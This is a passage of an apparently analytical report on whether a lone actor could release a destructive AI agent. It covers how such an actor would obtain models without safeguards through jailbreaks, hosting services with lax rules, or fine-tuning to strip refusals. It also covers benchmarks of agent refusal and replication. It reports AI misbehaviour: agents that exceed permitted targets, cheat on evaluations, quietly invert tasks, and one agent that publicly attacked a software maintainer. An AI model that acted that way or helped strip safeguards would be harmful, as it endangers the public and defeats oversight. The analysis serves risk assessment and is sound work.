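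In their brief, Byman and Subrahmanian see a bigger danger in cults and nihilists who want mass casualties for their own sake than in political terrorists. Even very brutal political terrorists have supporters whom they would rather not kill. They mention "nihilistic violent extremists", a category that the Federal Bureau of Investigation has recently publicised, who commit crimes mainly because they hate society as a whole and hope to make it collapse. Such people have no supporters to lose, and the prospect of indiscriminate harm, which would put off a political movement, would attract them.

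An easy method would also attract people whose hatred isn't strong enough to make them spend a year preparing or face a victim. This makes the number of possible users larger than the record of past attacks suggests, but it would also make the average user less able. Someone who chooses an agent because it takes so little effort is poorly equipped to fix problems when it fails, and would be relying on it for nearly everything after the first instruction.

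## How a small actor obtains a capable model with weak safeguards

Someone who uses an agent to save effort needs a model that can do the work and won't refuse. The companies that own the best models of late 2026 keep the weights (the trained parameters) on their own computers and monitor their customers. A person with a destructive goal could try to misuse one of these models, steal one, rent access from a company with looser rules, or download an open-weight model and run it without company supervision.

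### Misusing, renting and stealing

People find ways to jailbreak models on well-guarded services, but a released agent has to keep getting past both the model's trained refusals and the provider's filters for its whole run, and every step gives the provider another chance to notice. If the provider had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching the agent at each step, the agent's chance of going unnoticed for 5,000 steps would be 0.999^5000, or about 0.7 per cent. The attacker's real odds would be better, because a monitor that misses one disguised request will probably miss similar ones, but a long run is still much harder to hide than a single conversation.

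Safeguards differ a lot between companies. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tried simple techniques for getting past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The techniques worked in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, but failed against safeguarded versions of Claude, the model family of the American company Anthropic. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so they were partly evaluating their own company's product. The failure of simple techniques is also only weak evidence that Claude's safeguards would stop a skilled and patient attacker. Some closed services also let customers train a hosted model further, which can override its guardrails (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

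Using a hosted service with lax rules is less trouble. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave hacking tasks to Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model refused none of them. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI used the version Moonshot offers to customers online. The host can still close an account, but several companies can host the same open-weight model, so a customer turned away by one can try another.

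Theft would give the attacker the strongest model, possibly one not yet released. But it is the least likely route for one person, who would have to break into a well-defended company, copy a very large file unnoticed and find computers that could run it. A state or an employee seems a more plausible thief. If they put the weights online, anyone else could use them like those of an open-weight model, except that nobody would have prepared the model for release.

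### Why nobody can take back an open-weight model

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its means of stopping misuse. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists them: detecting and disrupting misuse, improving safeguards as people find holes, controlling who has access, and withdrawing the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Anyone can copy the file, pass it on and run it on private machines, so the company cannot make the model closed again.

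When the provider of a closed model finds that its filters miss some kind of request, it can update them for every customer. The publisher of an open-weight model can only offer a corrected version, which someone who wants to misuse the model has little reason to install. The publisher also can't see how people use the model, so it may never learn of the problem.

Licences are not much of a barrier either. Many open-weight models come with terms that forbid harmful uses, but those terms will not deter someone planning a massacre. They are hard to enforce even against large organisations. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it.

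### Removing the refusals

A model's trained refusals are stored in the same parameters as everything else it has learned, so anyone who has the parameters can remove the refusals with further training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI did this to the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, while its scores on a hard science test held steady. OpenAI has unusually good engineers, but the literature that Tse and colleagues review suggests that far less skill is enough. A small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training, and ordinary training on harmless material sometimes weakens it by accident.

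Most people would not need to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because once one capable person has done so and put the result online, anyone can download it. Wallace and colleagues point out that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public. A small actor therefore needs a level of skill closer to that required to install software than to train a model.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive further training. According to Tse and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes this work as promising but so far hard to do robustly. One approach, "unlearning", trains a finished model to forget dangerous material. It has tended to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and a small amount of further training, even on unrelated text, has restored it. Tse and colleagues also warn that the usual tests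 can make such safeguards look more durable than they are. Two of the four organisations behind this evidence are companies with a commercial interest, but Z.ai, which co-wrote this framework, has no obvious motive to exaggerate how weak open-weight safeguards are.

Refusals were barely an obstacle in several recent tests. AISI found its evaluations of open-weight models "largely unimpeded by safeguards", and the original gpt-oss never refused a task in OpenAI's hacking tests. But these tests used the kind of exercises that security students do, and a model that helps with those might still refuse an openly murderous goal.

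### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before August 2025, developers of open-weight models mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues thought this was the wrong measure because an attacker would modify the model first. They set out to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before OpenAI published it, and to measure how dangerous it became.

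"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" considers an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but has technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. That is a sensible assumption for a worst-case study, but this attacker is much better equipped than the small actor in the released-agent scenario. The researchers used OpenAI's own training methods on the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion parameters. They trained it to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained one version on biology with access to a web browser and another on hacking exercises.

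The comparison models were OpenAI's closed model o3, with its refusals removed for the biology tests, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical know-how but scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's other tests. On four outside tests from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was still much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On one set of long written questions, the released model scored zero because it always refused to answer, while the modified one scored higher than the experts,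 who got about 20 per cent.

By contrast, training gpt-oss on 264 hacking exercises hardly improved its performance, and every version scored at or below o3. In the simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of the professional-level exercises. That many attempts might be practical against a private copy of a program but would attract attention on a live system.

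OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already freely available, but would not significantly advance it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers agreed that even a version fine-tuned for misuse did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability threshold in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI published the weights.

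OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in this result. But its study design was stricter than other developers' usual practice, and it disclosed the study's limitations. The training datasets were fairly small, and the scaffolds were simple. OpenAI also did not retrain the rival models, so it probably underestimated how dangerous those could be made. The comparison is now the most outdated part of the study because it used models from mid-2025. OpenAI warned that if progress continued, even small open models might reach High capability. A good result for gpt-oss is no evidence about an open-weight model from December 2026.

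### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it never learned, so developers can defend against misuse by filtering hazardous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences available. In the studies they cite, filtered models resisted later harmful training far better than models that developers had patched after training, and performed no worse on unrelated tasks.

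The evidence from gpt-oss is less encouraging. OpenAI filtered the model's training text for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. They removed the refusals from both models and expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but the two scored about the same. Half of a large dataset may simply be enough to learn from. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering.

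Filtering training data has two bigger problems as a defense against a released agent. First, an agent has tools, and a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a search engine or a user supplies. Second, filtering works better on facts than on skills. Much of what makes a model good at attacking computers also makes it good at programming, and no developer will leave programming skills out.

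Moonshot tried something narrower with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw, and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. The model still did well on AISI's simulated attacks (described below), so either the reduction was modest or the model could attack in other ways. Further training might also restore the lost ability, given the poor record of unlearning.

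### How far open-weight models lag behind

An open-weight model will do whatever its user trains it to do, but it is usually weaker than the best closed model. The open-weight lag is the time between a capability appearing in closed models and appearing in open-weight ones. During this lag, defenders have the better tools.

Several groups measure how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into an index of general capability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a similar index to computer security. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, run their own tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can finish. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days since a public closed model first reached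 the best open-weight model's score.

| Source | Published | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability, average | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Computer security | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model | About 6 months overall, 4 on security |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
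| Barry | October 2026 | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability, best model | 93 days |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeated a longer Epoch estimate of the lag, six months to a year, according to Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). That range now looks too long for general capability, though its lower end fits Barry's figure for security.

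Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones differ partly because they were made on different dates. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, Raschka's method put it 64 days behind. A month later the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. The lag grows by a day each day and drops with each major open-weight release. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public could use. Open-weight models are further behind the stronger models that companies keep private.

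The gap between open and closed models also depends on the subject. Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number does not show which capabilities the open models have matched. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI tested how far models could get in exploiting 41 known flaws in the Chrome web browser. According to The Decoder, the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, while Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, averaged 32.2 per cent. The American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. A model that is three months behind on a general index can be much further behind on the hardest tasks, which may be the ones that matter for a catastrophe.

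It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Its July figure was lower, though in December it judged that the gap had "broadly held". Epoch's general figure rose slightly. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates the gap would close in about 11 months, but there have been too few model generations to put much weight on that projection.

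### Checking the lag against a test network

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that AISI built for testing. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. If the lag is four to seven months, as AISI puts it, an open-weight model would complete the attack between August and November 2026. Barry's figure for the lag would put this in October or November.

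In July this still looked some way off, because GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model for such work, got only about a third of the way through. But that summer TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 had completed a simulated network attack, and Moonshot then published its weights. If the simulated network was The Last Ones, open-weight models reached this capability at the early end of the forecast or slightly before it.

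Firmer evidence came in the autumn from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares the two models on three newer networks with stronger security. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June, two months after Mythos Preview, and the weights of K3.1 Pro came out in November, so the lag was about five months. A model that performs this well on the newer networks would very probably manage the older, weaker one too. The forecast was therefore right, even though the spring jump was one of the largest AISI had seen and AISI had declined to predict whether open-weight models would repeat it.

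Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models similar to Mythos Preview had "now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3. Barry's index places GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of early 2026, which predate Mythos Preview. Both can be true if GLM-5.3 has the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview but to a lesser degree. Either way, a person who wants the abilities the best closed model had in the spring has had to wait until roughly the autumn.

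### What it costs to run one

Anyone can download the largest open-weight models, but hardly anyone can run them at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing them takes 1.4 terabytes of memory in a heavily compressed format that uses half a byte for each, or 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A top graphics card for a home computer has about 32 gigabytes, so even the compressed version would fill more than forty of them. Five of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips, which have 288 gigabytes each, would barely hold it, and a machine like that is something a company or a university would buy.

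Tse and colleagues infer from such requirements that the risk from the very largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. That seems right for retraining the models or running them on one's own hardware. It is less convincing for only using them, because people can rent a server and keep control of the model or, more simply, pay a company that already hosts it.

Renting by use is cheap. An agent's running cost depends mainly on how many tokens, or fragments of words, the model reads and writes. AISI priced a 100-million-token attempt at one of its networks, using the developers' advertised prices in July 2026:

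- about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6
- about $46 for GLM-5.2
- $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model

Faisal gives a cost of about $42 per successful run for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December. An agent that used 100 million tokens every day for a year would cost roughly $17,000 with GLM-5.2 and $430 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Many individuals could afford $17,000, and almost anybody could afford $430. AISI notes that it used other hosts for the open-weight models, so actual costs may differ.

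Cost therefore does not rule out a small actor, but it affects how easily they can be traced and stopped. Renting hardware leaves a payment record, and the rental company can turn the machine off, which restores some of the control lost when the weights were published. Only an actor who owns the hardware avoids this, and for now they must settle for a smaller, less capable model. Smaller models are also improving, so this protection is temporary, though it lasts longer than the open-weight lag.

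### Marginal risk and the argument over its baseline

A model's marginal risk is the danger it adds beyond existing tools. Nearly all the disagreement about marginal risk is over how much risk there would be without the model.

Suppose a certain kind of attack succeeds 5 per cent of the time without AI, 10 per cent with the best existing open-weight model and 12 per cent with a new one. The new model raises the success rate by 2 percentage points compared with the existing model, and by 7 compared with no AI. A developer deciding whether to release the new model will naturally consider the 2-point increase, since withholding it would not take the older models away, but the 7-point increase is the relevant one for judging whether AI has made the world more dangerous.

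The smaller figure has a flaw when developers use it repeatedly. If a rule permits any release that adds less than 3 percentage points of risk, five models that each add 2 would all pass, and together they would raise the original 10 per cent to 20. Wallace and colleagues saw this problem in their own method and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk, so that small increases do not add up to a total nobody would have accepted.

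The risk that open weights add is also hard to measure because it depends on how well closed models' safeguards hold. If those safeguards are easy to bypass, an attacker can already use the best model available, and an open-weight model that is five months behind adds almost no risk. If they hold, the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous capability adds nearly all of the risk. People who think open weights are harmless because jailbreaks exist disagree on this point with people who think closed models are safe because jailbreaks get caught. How well the safeguards hold probably varies with the task. Getting a single forbidden answer out of a closed model is much easier than running a hostile agent on it for a month, so the safeguards are likely to hold better against a released agent, which makes the marginal risk of open weights higher.

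Defenders use open-weight models too, and that benefit offsets some of the added risk. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Zhang adds that studies of marginal risk need a shared picture of what would have happened without the model, which is often hard to establish. Evaluators who agree on every test score can therefore still disagree about whether a release made anyone less safe.

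## Whether an agent accepts a harmful goal and keeps working on it

A capable model is useful to an attacker only if it is willing to work towards harm and able to keep at it. ChaosGPT agreed at once but made no progress, and a model that could do the work may decline. Researchers have mostly tested willingness with short, specific tasks and ability with harmless ones, so there is only indirect evidence on whether a model would pursue a harmful goal effectively for weeks.

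### Refusal in agent tasks

Companies first trained models to refuse harmful requests as chatbots, which only have to decline to answer. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) tested whether that training carries over to agents. It used 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and terrorism, and expanded them to 440 by varying the detail and adding hints. One task was to find a forger and order a fake passport. The tools were simulated, so the agents sent no real emails.

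Refusal rates ranged from 1.1 per cent of the requests for Mistral Large 2 to 88.3 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with GPT-4o at 48.9 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 85.2 per cent. Whether a model complies depends on how much its developer trained it to refuse and whether anyone has since undone that training. Publishing the weights does not by itself make a model compliant, since the models with the lowest and highest refusal rates are both open-weight.

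A simple jailbreak written for chatbots cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals to 16.7 per cent. On the tasks it then accepted, it scored 81.9 per cent, against 82 per cent on harmless versions of the same tasks, so the jailbreak barely affected how well it worked. GPT-4o sometimes accepted a task and then did the opposite without saying so, for example by writing a post that discouraged self-harm when told to encourage it. Someone who left such an agent running might not find out for a long time.

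Refusal also depends on the scaffold. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful agent tasks when the scaffold had no safety check and no explicit option to decline. Adding both raised their refusal rates above 90 per cent without any change to the models. A company that builds agents for its customers can add these features, but someone releasing a destructive agent chooses the scaffold and would leave the safety check out.

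Some requests are hard to recognise as harmful. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) gave models offensive security work, and six refused at most 5 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all closed models, never refused. The harder tasks involved only surveying a system and planning how to assess its weaknesses, which security firms routinely do for clients.

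By November 2026, closed models had become much stricter about this kind of work. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) used 430 tasks based on software flaws. For each task, they separately asked models to explain a flaw, demonstrate it, and turn it into a working attack. Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a demonstration or an attack. The three open-weight models together refused 15 of 3,870 requests, and each succeeded at 59 to 64 per cent of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check.

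Of the closed models' 5,614 refusals, 5,586 came from the provider's filters or from an automatic switch to another model. The test therefore mostly measured the services' protections rather than the models' own. This doesn't prove that the models themselves were willing, because a filter that acts first hides what the model would have done. The filters were sometimes late. Claude Opus 4.8 processed about 247,000 tokens on average before a filter stopped it, and in 12 cases across two models, the agent produced a working demonstration or attack before the refusal.

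The difference between closed and open-weight models also appears outside computer security. *SafeArena* (2025) tested agents that use websites. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused over 57 per cent of direct harmful requests, while the open-weight Qwen-2-VL-72B rarely refused, even when the wording was openly hateful. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where a harmful action was a step towards finishing. Five closed-model configurations took the harmful action in at most 3.6 per cent of cases. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, took it in 51.9 and 37.8 per cent of cases respectively, even though both reasoned before acting.

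However, a low harm score does not always mean that an agent was unwilling to cause harm. One configuration of GPT-6.1 Sol caused harm in only 0.2 per cent of the *SEAM* runs, but in 93 per cent of runs it got stuck in a loop until it ran out of steps.

None of these tests gave a model an explicit goal of killing people and left it to work for weeks. But refusal is a weak obstacle for someone with an open-weight model, even before they remove it by retraining.

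### Obedience and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, may raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that surpasses humans in virtually every cognitive capacity, but they think a milder form of the problem may exist today.

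They start from the fact that a malicious person needs a controllable system, because nobody can use an AI to carry out a long plan if it pursues goals of its own. Alignment techniques provide that control. Training on human feedback makes a model more helpful and accurate, and another technique steers a model by directly altering its internal activity. Both can serve bad ends as well as good ones. Constitutional AI trains a model on feedback from another model, and the researchers who developed it acknowledged that it makes "pernicious systems" easier to train.

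One reply is that a model need not be aligned with its user. If developers trained it to care about everyone its actions affect, it would have reason to refuse a user who wanted to hurt people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept the logic of this reply, and grant that a superhumanly capable AI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed most of the time.

They doubt that this will happen in practice. Training may instil the resistance only partly, and customers don't want an assistant that fights their instructions. Some safety researchers are also working towards corrigibility, the property of letting people correct a system's goals, but people could also use it to give the system harmful goals. The most serious problem in the released-agent scenario is that anyone with the weights can train away a model's values, just as they can its refusals. Good values therefore give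 the least protection in open-weight models and the most on closed services, which already have other defences.

The paper also distinguishes static alignment, in which a system's goals match a person's now, from dynamic alignment, in which they keep matching as the person's wishes change. It judges dynamic alignment more open to misuse because it allows more sophisticated plans. But a released agent doesn't need dynamic alignment, because its user gives one instruction and doesn't intend to change it. A system that would be frustrating as an assistant because it didn't adapt to new wishes could still be obedient enough for this purpose.

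After the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is an improvement, but a malicious user would also want a model that reliably keeps to its assigned target, if they could get one without the refusals.

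### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of how far an agent can get by itself is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, calculates it. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and records how long the successful ones take. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

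P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the agent's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If b were 1, an agent would complete a task ten times as long as its horizon about one time in eleven.

The horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent runs. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because each step of a long task, in METR's sense, depends on earlier ones. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so they are closer to a freelancer's times than to those of an employee who knows the code.

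*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure on 20 November, with new tasks far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would reach a working year in about 20 months. Mozilla put open-weight models 4.4 months behind on task length, so the best of them would now be able to finish tasks that take a person around two working days.

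The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried. However, a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

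Sometimes testing yields no usable figure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its estimate depended heavily on how it treated cheating, which it detected more often than in any other public model it had evaluated. Research & Development World, a trade publication, reports estimates of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 if METR discarded those attempts, and over 270 if they counted as success. METR considered none of these robust. An agent that cheats this way would be a poor choice for a goal that nobody can check, since it might only appear to make progress.

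### Work without a right answer

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can mark. Agents do worse on tasks that lack either. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is partly because companies train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success and works best when a computer can check that success quickly.

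Epoch AI tested models on work closer to an ordinary job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning a research project, and judged the results by the standard they apply to people. In October the two leading models averaged 65 per cent. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test in November with six models, including successors to both leading models, and none met the employee standard on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

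These habits are bad for an agent with a vast goal, because its first plan will almost certainly be wrong. But Epoch's staff judged the work by whether they would accept it from a colleague, and an attacker has lower standards. An agent that produces mediocre plans could still do harm if one of them was good enough and the agent could recognise which one.

An agent can also gradually stop pursuing its goal while remaining competent, which researchers call goal drift. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) tested this by giving agents an explicit goal and then exposing them to competing objectives. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, but every model drifted to some degree. That run is short by current standards, since AISI allowed 100 million tokens for one attempt at a test network. The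 models are also old, so the result is weak evidence of how today's agents behave over weeks.

An agent that drifts from its goal probably hurts the attacker's chances, because most of what it might do instead of mass murder is harmless. A scaffold can repeat the goal at every step, as Auto-GPT did, which should help keep the agent from forgetting it. Repetition helps less if the agent gradually reinterprets the goal or works on a subtask that no longer serves it.

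### Agents that private individuals have left running

People now commonly let AI agents act on their own. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 publicly available tools for agents. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of use that went to tools for changing things, rather than reading or analysing them, rose from 27 to 65 per cent. Most use was for software development. Stein estimated use from downloads, so the figures don't show what agents did with the tools.

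The best-known private deployments came in early 2026 with OpenClaw, a free, open-source personal agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. It ran on the user's computer and connected a language model of their choice to their files and messaging apps. It could also resume work at intervals without a new message. This was much like Auto-GPT's continuous mode three years earlier, but with models that could complete tasks.

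In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project required a human to be responsible for contributions. The agent then looked up his past work and used it in a blog post that attacked him by name, accusing him of prejudice against AI and of guarding his own position. The agent soon apologized.

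It is only partly known how much of this a person directed. After Shambaugh published an account of the affair, the agent's anonymous operator came forward and said they had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared. But they had given the agent a combative personality in its standing instructions, and they sent it brief messages from time to time. Nobody has independently confirmed the operator's version, so a person could still have written or prompted the post.

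If the operator was truthful, an agent without a destructive goal chose a human target, researched him and published something meant to damage him, all without a specific order. That goes well beyond ChaosGPT's tweets about the Tsar Bomba. But it took only a few steps, all of which agents do well, and the hostility ended within days. The incident is better evidence that operators fail to supervise their agents than that an agent can sustain a campaign.

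### Why "destroy humanity" is harder than a long coding task

A coding agent can run its program to see whether it works, and if it doesn't, an error message often helps locate the problem. An agent told to destroy humanity can't rehearse the whole plan, and nothing it does in the first month shows it whether its approach will work. The model has also had no comparable practice in training, since no developer can reward it for successes of this kind.

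An agent can be much more likely to complete a long plan if it can tell when a step has failed and try again. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each about as hard as a working week of human labour, and the agent has a 50 per cent chance of success each time it tries a step. If it gets one try per step, it completes the plan with probability 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. If it can tell when a step has failed and try up to three more times, its chance at each step rises to 94 per cent and its chance of completing all ten rises to about 52 per cent, even though it is no more skilled.

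The second figure overstates the agent's chances because it assumes that each new attempt is independent of the last. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the last group. The calculation also assumes that failure has no consequences, which is true of a coding exercise but rarely of a crime. A failed attempt can alert people, who may then close off the route or look for the agent, and billions of people would oppose this goal as soon as they learned of it.

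These difficulties are smaller for less ambitious goals. An agent trying to break into a particular company's computers can tell whether it has got in. An attacker who wanted to cause $1 billion in damage could give the agent a goal made up largely of such tasks, and the time-horizon results would then apply much more directly, though they would still overstate the agent's chances of success wherever the tests had no defenders. An agent told to end humanity would have to find a series of checkable tasks that led to that outcome, and choosing them requires the sort of open-ended judgement on which current models do worst.

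## Whether a released agent can keep itself running and spread

An agent that runs on its owner's computer stops when somebody switches the computer off. This may not matter for a quick attack, because the agent could finish before anyone reacts. But a plan that takes months gives the police, a hosting company or the owner's family plenty of time to find the machine. An agent capable of autonomous replication could pay its own bills and run copies of itself on other computers, so it would be much harder to stop.

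### What an independent agent needs

An agent can keep running without its owner only if it has computing power, money and a copy of the model, and nobody shuts it down.

An agent's scaffold would fit on almost any computer, but its model may be enormous and so harder to copy. A thousand copies of ChaosGPT's scaffold would all have stopped working once OpenAI cut off access to the model. An agent can run without such a provider only if it has the model's weights and a machine that can run them.

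An AI agent differs from the self-copying programs of the past in the hardware it needs. In November 1988, the Morris Worm infected thousands of computers within a day, around a tenth of those on the internet. It was a small program, and the machines it reached could run it. Very few machines can hold a copy of the largest open-weight models, and those machines are expensive, so their owners have good reason to notice when someone else is using them. A smaller model would run on more machines but would be worse at everything else, including keeping itself running.

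Most research on this subject concerns an AI that escapes from its developer. It would have to get hold of its own weights and find and pay for somewhere to run, all without anyone's permission. Someone who releases an agent on purpose can do most of this for it. They can legally download an open-weight model, rent or buy a computer, put money in an account and restart the program when it crashes, none of which requires the agent to be clever. At the July 2026 price of about $46 for 100 million tokens with GLM-5.2, $5,000 would run an agent that uses 100 million tokens a day for about three and a half months.

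Human help can expose the operator, though, because accounts and payments lead back to a person, and whoever finds that person can usually find the agent. An operator who wants to stay hidden therefore has a reason to leave the agent to run without help, even if it does so badly. The help also ends if the operator dies. Several of the people who seem most likely to want mass death, such as the Palm Springs bomber, planned to die in their own attacks, so they could not have kept paying for an agent's accounts or repairing its servers afterward.

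An agent can already keep running for a few months with a willing person's support. Continuing after that person dies, goes to prison or loses interest is much harder, and nearly all the evidence below is about this harder case.

### RepliBench and the tests that followed

In an early paper, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's abilities to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new problems it encounters. Their team was part of the Alignment Research Center and later became METR.

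In 2025, *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, broke replication down much further, into four areas: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights out of wherever they are stored, setting up a copy on new computers, and staying on those computers for long periods. It tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families. In one family, the agent had to set up a working copy of itself on another machine in a test network, and the examiners checked whether that copy could then do the same. All the tests ran in sealed environments, with imitation payment firms and cloud providers where possible.

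*RepliBench* found no credible threat of self-replication from any of the five models, although they succeeded at many of the parts and were improving fast. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of passing within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, but in only 9 on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models did fairly well at starting rented computers and at copying weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass companies' identity checks for new customers and to set up copies that would keep working for long.

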